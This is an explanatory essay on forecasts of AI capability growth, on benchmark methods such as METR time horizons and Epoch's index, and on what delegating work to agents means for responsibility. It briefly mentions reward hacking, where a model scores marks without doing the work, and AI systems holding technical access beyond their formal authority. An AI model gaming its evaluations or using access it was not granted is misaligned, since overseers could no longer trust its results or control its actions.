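# Whether AI capabilities will keep improving over the coming decades, and what that means for delegating important tasks to machines

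## The forecast and the argument that rests on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing software or diagnosing an illness. The best-known systems today are general-purpose models, which handle many kinds of task, and the most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. Capability means what an AI system can do under given conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

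Much writing on AI in law and ethics starts from a forecast about capability. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) gives the growth of autonomous decision-making by machines as the reason "to rethink responsibility". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which considers giving AI agents a legal status of their own, predicts that autonomous machines will inevitably create more cases in which it is unclear who should be held responsible. The full argument has six steps.

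1. AI systems have become much more capable in recent years, and the gains are real.
2. Whatever produced those gains will go on working, or something else will take its place.
3. So capability will rise over the coming decades, despite setbacks.
4. People will hand more consequential tasks to systems that are more capable and cheaper.
5. Law and morality tie responsibility to people who know and control what happens.
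6. So the more people delegate, the more depends on deciding who answers when something goes wrong.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about the past, which existing evidence can confirm or refute. Steps 2 and 3 are forecasts about a technology. Step 4 is a forecast about what people and organisations will do with that technology, and it could be wrong even if the forecasts about the technology are right. Step 5 combines a factual claim, that courts and people making ordinary moral judgements look for knowledge and control, with a normative claim that they ought to. Step 6 is also normative, because it concerns what people ought to settle.

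### How a modern model is made and used

Nearly every frontier model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learns from examples rather than following rules written by programmers. Training software measures its errors on the examples and adjusts the connections to reduce them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes pretraining as the first stage of development, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Engineers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. The largest runs have probably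 passed 10^26 FLOP, and a frontier run costs about $500 million in computing alone.

Developers then refine the model, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards what scores well. Human raters can provide the scores. In mathematics and programming, software can also check the answers automatically, so the model can practise on huge numbers of problems without a person marking each one.

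A model also needs computing after training, because it has to run each time somebody uses it. Engineers call this inference, and the computing it takes is inference compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do better with more inference compute. The definition of capability has to mention conditions because the same model is more capable when it gets more of this computing.

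In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, published figures that show how much the later stages of training can add. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. He also scored them on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but its score of 137 is lower than o1's.

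So a large gain came with hardly any improvement in pretraining, which is the kind of replacement step 2 relies on. Developers found a new source of gains when they needed one, but this single case doesn't show that there will always be another to find.

An agent is a model in a loop with tools, such as a browser, a command line and some form of memory. It plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans the next one. This matters a good deal for responsibility, because an agent may act on a bad decision with no person involved, whereas someone still has to choose whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice.

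Step 1 could fail if benchmark scores had risen but useful ability had not. Some models have trained on the questions later used to test them, and benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out much of the complexity of real work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them by 19% on complex tasks. That study predates the models of 2026, but the same concern remains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular charts of time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) badly overstate what AI does on real research work. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. Yet the same essay calls present capabilities impressive, and task length still grows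 in the OpenAI data, though far more slowly than the charts suggest. The dispute is therefore about the size of the gains, and it gives little support to the view that there were none.

### Three forecasts under one name

"AI will keep improving" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One reading of the forecast is only that AI capabilities will keep rising, at whatever pace. This is a modest claim. A ten-year stall or an AI winter (a period in which funding and interest fall sharply after disappointed expectations) would not refute it, so long as progress later resumed. Only a lasting plateau would refute it, and some technologies do reach one. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots.

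The forecast that AI will keep improving can mean that capability will keep growing at its present pace. For that to happen, whatever sustains the pace must hold up year after year. An encouraging precedent is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years, which lasted five decades. A discouraging one is the discovery of antibiotics, which flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once researchers had found the drugs that were easy to find with their methods.

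Or it can mean that progress will speed up, mostly because AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI. There is now direct evidence for this. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR access to internal data and staff, and METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR puts the new rate at between about 1.3 and 3 times the earlier one and attributes most of the speed-up to AI (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi). METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for how long the acceleration can last.

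Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress clearly sped up on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. But those measures are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without a clear right answer.

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD's analysts considered all four plausible. METR's finding came nine months after that report and fits acceleration best, at least for one company. The difference between slow, steady and accelerating progress matters little to the six-step argument, because capability rises in all three cases and a rise at any pace is enough for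 step 3. A legal scholar therefore doesn't need evidence as strong as METR's numbers to show that courts will face new questions. The pace does affect how long legislators and judges have to answer them.

### Three years and three decades

A forecast for the next three years can draw on plans, factories and methods that already exist. Companies have announced large investments in data centres, and Bengio and colleagues mention plans by Meta to spend $65 billion and by OpenAI to spend $500 billion. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so much of the chip supply in that period depends on plants that are already standing or under construction. The methods that produced the latest models are known and still working.

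Very little of this helps forecast AI capabilities in 2050. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. A forecast three years ahead extends that trend by half the length of the record, but a forecast to 2050 extends it by twenty-four years, or four times the length of the record.

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that is unlikely to last for decades. Three more years of it would multiply compute by 125, and twenty-five years would multiply it by 5^25, or roughly 300 quadrillion. By 2030 the largest runs would already need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes. Bengio and colleagues judge the growth feasible until around 2030 and consider the years after that much harder to forecast.

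So extrapolating a trend cannot support a forecast over decades. The long forecast has to rest on the second half of step 2, the claim that researchers will find another source of gains when one runs out. The evidence for that claim is the history of how technologies have or have not got past their limits, which is much better evidence that capabilities will improve than of how fast they will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises recent accounts of a gradual loss of human influence for details they leave out, and observes that these accounts share an assumption, sometimes unstated, of uninterrupted technological progress, which an argument about liability does not need.

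In one respect, a longer period makes it easier to forecast improvement. A stall from 2027 to 2035 would prove a three-year forecast wrong but not a thirty-year one, because progress would still have two decades to resume. Predictions of how fast capabilities will improve become less reliable with every year they cover. The claim that machines in 2055 will be able to do more than machines today does not weaken in the same way, but it is much less informative.

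### From ability to permission

Delegation means letting a system carry out a task or make a decision that would otherwise fall to a person. The usual argument for step 4 is competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that companies gain an advantage by replacing employees once AI does the work more quickly, cheaply and effectively, so each company feels pressure to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends this argument well beyond paid work, to decision-making, art and companionship. It adds that the process can reinforce itself, because companies that profit from the replacement can use their growing economic power to shape policy and opinion in its favour.

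Some delegation has already happened. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work since August 2026 and taken some part in more than 90% of it, so it has mostly helped rather than led. Anthropic is not a typical user, because it builds the model, knows its faults better than any customer could and has a strong incentive to use it.

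Elsewhere, capable systems can be slow to come into use. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI systems which match human diagnosticians in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely. A society could also decide to leave certain decisions to people, however good the machines are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a system's intelligence from its authority, meaning the decisions it may make on somebody's behalf. Letting a system act directly, rather than only recommend actions, removes the chance for a person to review them first. The paper also warns that a system may have technical access beyond its formal authority, so a written rule against delegation does not always prevent delegation.

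Slow adoption weakens step 4 in the short run, but it also makes the step less dependent on step 3. Even if the best models stopped improving tomorrow, hospitals, courts and companies would still need years to put existing capabilities to use, and delegation could keep growing during that time.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility, the simplest kind, means having caused an outcome. A toddler who pulls on a tablecloth is causally responsible for the broken plates. It would be unreasonable to blame the toddler because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, the powers that make someone a cause are different from the powers that make someone a fit target for blame.

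Moral responsibility is what makes praise or blame appropriate. Philosophers usually require that the person acted with enough freedom (the control condition) and was suitably aware of what they were doing and what might come of it (the knowledge condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example from a gym. John presses a button on the wall, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If somebody shoved John into the button, he lacked control. If he mistook it for a light switch, he lacked knowledge and seems to have an excuse. That excuse is much weaker if he never bothered to read a sign above the button explaining what it did, because most philosophers hold that ignorance does not excuse people who are at fault for it. Many also require only that the person could reasonably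 have foreseen the harm, not that they actually did.

Legal liability is a duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. It typically involves fault, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, but it can also exist without fault. For example, when a delivery driver carelessly dents a parked car, the driver's employer may have to pay despite having done nothing wrong.

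The delivery driver example shows where step 5 is most open to objection. Lawmakers can attach liability to someone who neither knew nor controlled what happened, as they have long done with employers and makers of defective products. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that legal responsibility is often a matter of convention, and that agreeing on who pays can leave the moral question unresolved. A country could settle every compensation claim over AI by statute and still have harms for which nobody is morally to blame.

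The moral disagreement is about how much control people keep over AI systems. *Responsible Autonomy* holds that these systems are artefacts fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users. If so, the existing rules of responsibility still work when people delegate tasks to machines. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) is more pessimistic. People can decide whether to use an AI system, but once it is running it may be too fast and too complex for anyone to intervene, and a justified decision to take a risk may not be enough to make someone morally responsible for the result. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) reports a consensus that AI systems still lack the kind of agency that moral or legal responsibility requires, so the blame cannot simply move to the machine. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap,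 in which someone ought to answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible.

Step 6 also has a weakness, since delegation can prevent harm as well as cause it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research finding that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, and that AI systems diagnose better than many doctors. A fault in an algorithm, once found, can also be easier to correct than a fault in a person. If machines make fewer mistakes than the people they replace, the total harm that anyone has to answer for could fall while delegation rises. That would be a good reason to delegate, but a patient whose tumour the software missed would still not know whether to claim against the hospital, the doctor who relied on the result or the company that sold the system.

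## How capability is measured and what the record shows

Step 1 of the argument, that AI systems have become much more capable, needs a measure of capability. The usual measure is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. This stops working once models answer nearly all of them correctly, because the score can barely rise. It also makes models released years apart hard to compare, because the older one will score close to zero on a test hard enough for the newer one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take people, which puts models from 2019 and 2025 on the same scale. Most of these researchers worked at METR, which has updated the measurements since.

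### The time-horizon method

The procedure has five steps.

1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from one second to about 30 hours.
2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, it counts as a one-hour task.
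3. The model attempts the same tasks as an agent, with tools, and software marks the results.
4. Analysts fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for a task of any length.
5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

Picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password might take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. Making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip takes eight hours.

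METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the testing in more detail. The people who attempt the tasks are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. The model tries each task six times. Reviewers then check for reward hacking, a form of cheating in which the model gets the marks without doing the work.

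The curve in step 4 is logistic, meaning S-shaped. A model with time horizon h has this chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers become close to 100%, and large negative numbers become close to 0%. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length changes σ's input by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls with each doubling. The analysts find the h and β that best match the model's results.

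A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, because the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 50%. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the chance rises to σ(1.2), or about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance falls to 23%. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio in real models.

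A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third. Users who know which kind of task is which can therefore do much better than 50%, but those who don't will find that running the model again often doesn't help.

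By METR's definition, a long task also has to be a single piece of work that can't easily be split up. An example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From seconds to a day

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, at about 30 seconds. By March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure METR researcher David Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),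 reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth has sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than tripling each year. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling about every four months. That is close to the fitted trend, but METR changed its tasks in between, so the two endpoints aren't strictly comparable.

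*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer expand so quickly. As of November, METR's figures showed no slowdown.

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks long enough to measure the models. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable because so few of its tasks were that long. Lee gives an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

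The November update added longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to work that software can check, where models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

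### One scale from many benchmarks

Few benchmarks come with human completion times. Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) manages without them by working out difficulty from the models' own scores. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The basic formula is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is the same S-shaped function as before. If a question has b = 0 and a = 1, a model with ability 1 gets it right 73% of the time and a model with ability −1 gets it right 27% of the time. With a = 3, the same two models would score 95% and 5%, so a single answer would be far better evidence of which model was stronger. The ECI uses the formula with a whole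 benchmark in place of the question, to predict a model's score on that benchmark.

A computer estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the published scores. Two models don't need to have been tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect their benchmarks. A model from 2022 and one from 2026 can therefore share a scale, even though hardly any single test suits both.

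The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add ten to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every value of the slope parameter a. Epoch AI therefore fixes its scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

METR's formula has the same structure, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. The important difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from which models fail. The results still agree fairly well. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to four doublings, or a time horizon sixteen times as long.

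### Testing for acceleration

A curve with enough bends will fit almost any set of past results, so it is easy to see acceleration in a chart. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore judged curves by how well they predicted later results. The analysts fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the process.

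They tried eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepen over time: a logarithmic curve that steepens only slightly, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

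Epoch AI applied the curves to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Across the first three metrics combined, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's later figures are consistent with this, since the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, meaning progress became nearly twice as fast.

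WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. This may be because a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions like these. If that is right, the speed-up came partly from training on particular kinds of work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change of pace.

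The study's evidence that progress has sped up is much stronger than its evidence for any account of what comes next. On individual metrics, several of the curves in which progress keeps accelerating, such as a hyperbola, predicted about as well as a pair of lines, which describes a single change of pace followed by steady progress. Epoch AI therefore could not settle on one growth rate. It could not isolate the cause either, because developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months that models started to reason in writing.

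### Exams and open problems

Scores on ordinary benchmarks have risen quickly too. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. In early 2025 the best model in the paper introducing the exam, by Phan and colleagues, scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools. Part of the rise comes from how the exam was made, because its makers kept questions that the best models of the time got wrong, which lowered the starting score. Kwa and colleagues point out that this practice biases comparisons between models and people. Still, the later gains required models to answer questions that earlier models had got wrong.

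ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but on the standard setup Astra scored 70.3% the same month.

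Unsolved mathematical problems provide another kind of evidence, because a model cannot have memorised their solutions. In November 2026 Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Anthropic also proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the still-open question of whether P equals NP.

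In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four.

Such results are hard to place on either of the scales above. METR can't time skilled people on a proof that no one had found. A list of solved problems also leaves out the failed attempts, so it gives no success rate. But the list does rule out the idea that benchmark gains came only from training on the answers.

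### Unrealistic tasks and too few testers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. One complaint is that the tasks are artificial, and much of the evidence for this comes from METR itself. Software marks every task, so the benchmark excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The model never has to deal with anyone else. Resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks carry the risk of a mistake as serious as deleting a customer's records.

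Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. So artificial tasks probably make the horizons too long without creating the upward trend. This only partly answers the objection, because software graded even the messiest tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks inside the company on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

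Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own contacts. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, but that comes to fewer than five attempts per task. The times also depend heavily on who does the task. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

METR treats the length of each task as if it were known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those lengths through to the final results. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another, if it affected every task, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

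Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if METR's testers all take twice as long as they should, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the time horizons take to double is unchanged. At a doubling every 3.6 months, even a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months.

The known errors also partly offset each other. People new to a project work slowly, which makes tasks look longer than they are for an expert. But METR averages only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter, because people who give up would often have needed more time than those who finish. On the original tasks of a minute or longer, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

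ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and true growth has been even faster than the published figures show. METR has the data that would settle this, and ErnestScribbler asks for it in the post.

### The shape of the curve and the 50% bar

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons for much of 2025. A model that happened to be good at a few of those tasks could get a much longer measured horizon. The tasks added since have helped, but METR (2026) still reports that its choice of tasks often makes the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Fitting a logistic curve adds some uncertainty too, since other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons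 of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relation between human time and difficulty for AI from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and it rose at a nearly steady rate outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

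Some of the growth before 2025 was thus less impressive than it looked, because models were improving over a range where longer tasks don't get harder. This can't explain the growth since then. The best models' time horizons had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, and they have lengthened faster since, over a range where longer tasks do get harder.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% success standard, which few people would accept from an employee or a surgeon. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate from a lower level. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours, compared with about 16 hours for the 50% horizon. Marcus wants to see horizons at 95% or 99%, which METR does not have. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result.

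For the invented model with a two-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it extends the curve so far from the data, and METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the others. But a model with a two-hour horizon could still be unsafe to leave alone for even a minute's work, and that matters more for delegation than the two-hour figure.

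### Whether capability has units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection, which better testing wouldn't remove. Calling progress exponential, or one model a big leap, requires an interval scale, on which each step is the same size. Temperature has such a scale, since a degree Celsius is the same difference anywhere on it, but Lewis argues that AI capability does not. Benchmark scores measure something related to capability, but a small increase in score may reflect a huge increase in what a model can do, or hardly any.

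The mathematics of the ECI supports Lewis. The spacing between models depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes, and a curve of another shape could keep the models in the same order but space them differently. Time horizons have the same problem, even though an hour is a real unit, because they measure human work. Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal steps in human work are not equal steps in difficulty for a machine.

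The choice of scale matters most for claims about acceleration. Suppose models released in four successive years score 1, 4, 9 and 16. The yearly gains are 3, 5 and 7, so progress is speeding up. Taking the square root of every score keeps the models in the same order, but the scores become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the yearly gains are all equal. If only the order means anything, neither set of scores is more correct.

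Epoch AI's result is open to this objection, but it is still some evidence. One of its scales is based on human working hours and another on the pattern of models' failures, and both show faster progress with reasoning models. That agreement would be unlikely if the acceleration came only from how the scales were constructed. However, both scales rely on programming and mathematics, so they could share a distortion.

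Step 1 requires only that later models can do more than earlier ones, and any scale that ranks models correctly can show that. Units become necessary when someone has to decide whether a system is good enough for a particular job. A hospital choosing software to read its scans needs to know how many tumours per thousand the software will miss, and neither hours nor index points can be converted into that figure.

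## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

Most employers considering an AI system for a task have only test scores to judge it by. Those scores can rise faster than the system's usefulness at work, even if nobody cheats.

### Why scores run ahead of usefulness

Developers who use reinforcement learning favour tasks that software can score, as do benchmark designers. Models therefore get the most practice on the kind of task that is most common in benchmarks. The skills they gain are real but make up more of a test than of most jobs. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example.

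The tasks in tests are self-contained, while real work often involves other people and shifting goals, a contrast Lee also draws. Suppose a manager asks an employee to find out why customers are leaving. There is no answer key. The sales team may be slow to share its records, the manager may decide halfway through that the real worry is prices, and a wrong conclusion could lead the company to drop a good product.

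Test scores also leave out the time people spend finding and redoing failed work. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a task that takes a person two hours. If checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, the person spends 80 minutes on average, because they always do the check and in half the cases spend another two hours redoing the work. That saves a third of the time. If checking takes an hour, the average is two hours and the agent saves no time, although its test score is the same.

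### OpenAI's record of its own research

Some of the most detailed evidence about real work comes from inside AI companies, which can see what their staff ask agents to do and how it turns out. Between March and October 2026, the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours.

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report in September. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded. Nobody timed a person doing the same work, so the task lengths are estimates too. The analysts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of the work whose quality is hardest to judge, so even this sample of real work may lean towards tasks with checkable results. The November figures come from an updated version of the method.

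In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November figures cover what agents finished on their own, so a researcher who is willing to guide them can expect agents to accomplish more.

Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

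These rates don't fit neatly with the idea that agents do well wherever software can check the answer. Agents did badly at serving code, which either runs or fails, but did well at writing messages to colleagues, whose quality no program can check. Communication tasks may be shorter, or serving code may depend on more of the company's other software. Whatever the reason, a single average success rate is little help in deciding what to delegate.

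OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will hand over more of that work, which raises the success rate without any improvement in the model. But people who come to trust their agents may also hand over harder work, which lowers the rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, provides some evidence that people are delegating more ambitious work. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for running agents, the share who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because a three-hour repair to familiar code and a three-hour search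 for an unexplained fault count as equally long.

An agent that fails at more than half of such tasks can still be very valuable. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. These are hypothetical choices by people who build the product. Some of the company's researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review. Their actual use of the agents is stronger evidence. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices.

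### Naam's case that the real figure is minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam quantifies the gap between popular charts and real research. Models at Google reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes, and models at OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes. Tests would lead one to expect that success rate on tasks 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

Those longer horizons come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on the capabilities index into task lengths, not from direct measurement by METR. On METR's own chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Later models should do better than Mythos Preview, so the conversion may be about right, but roughly half of the 33-fold ratio depends on it.

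The 16-minute figure is also adjusted. Naam raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Such failures shorten an 80% horizon by a much larger proportion than a 50% one. If 15% of the requests to the invented model described earlier were impossible, its success rate could never exceed 85%, however short the task. Its 50% horizon would fall from two hours to about 80 minutes. Its 80% horizon would fall from 24 minutes to about five, because it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall.

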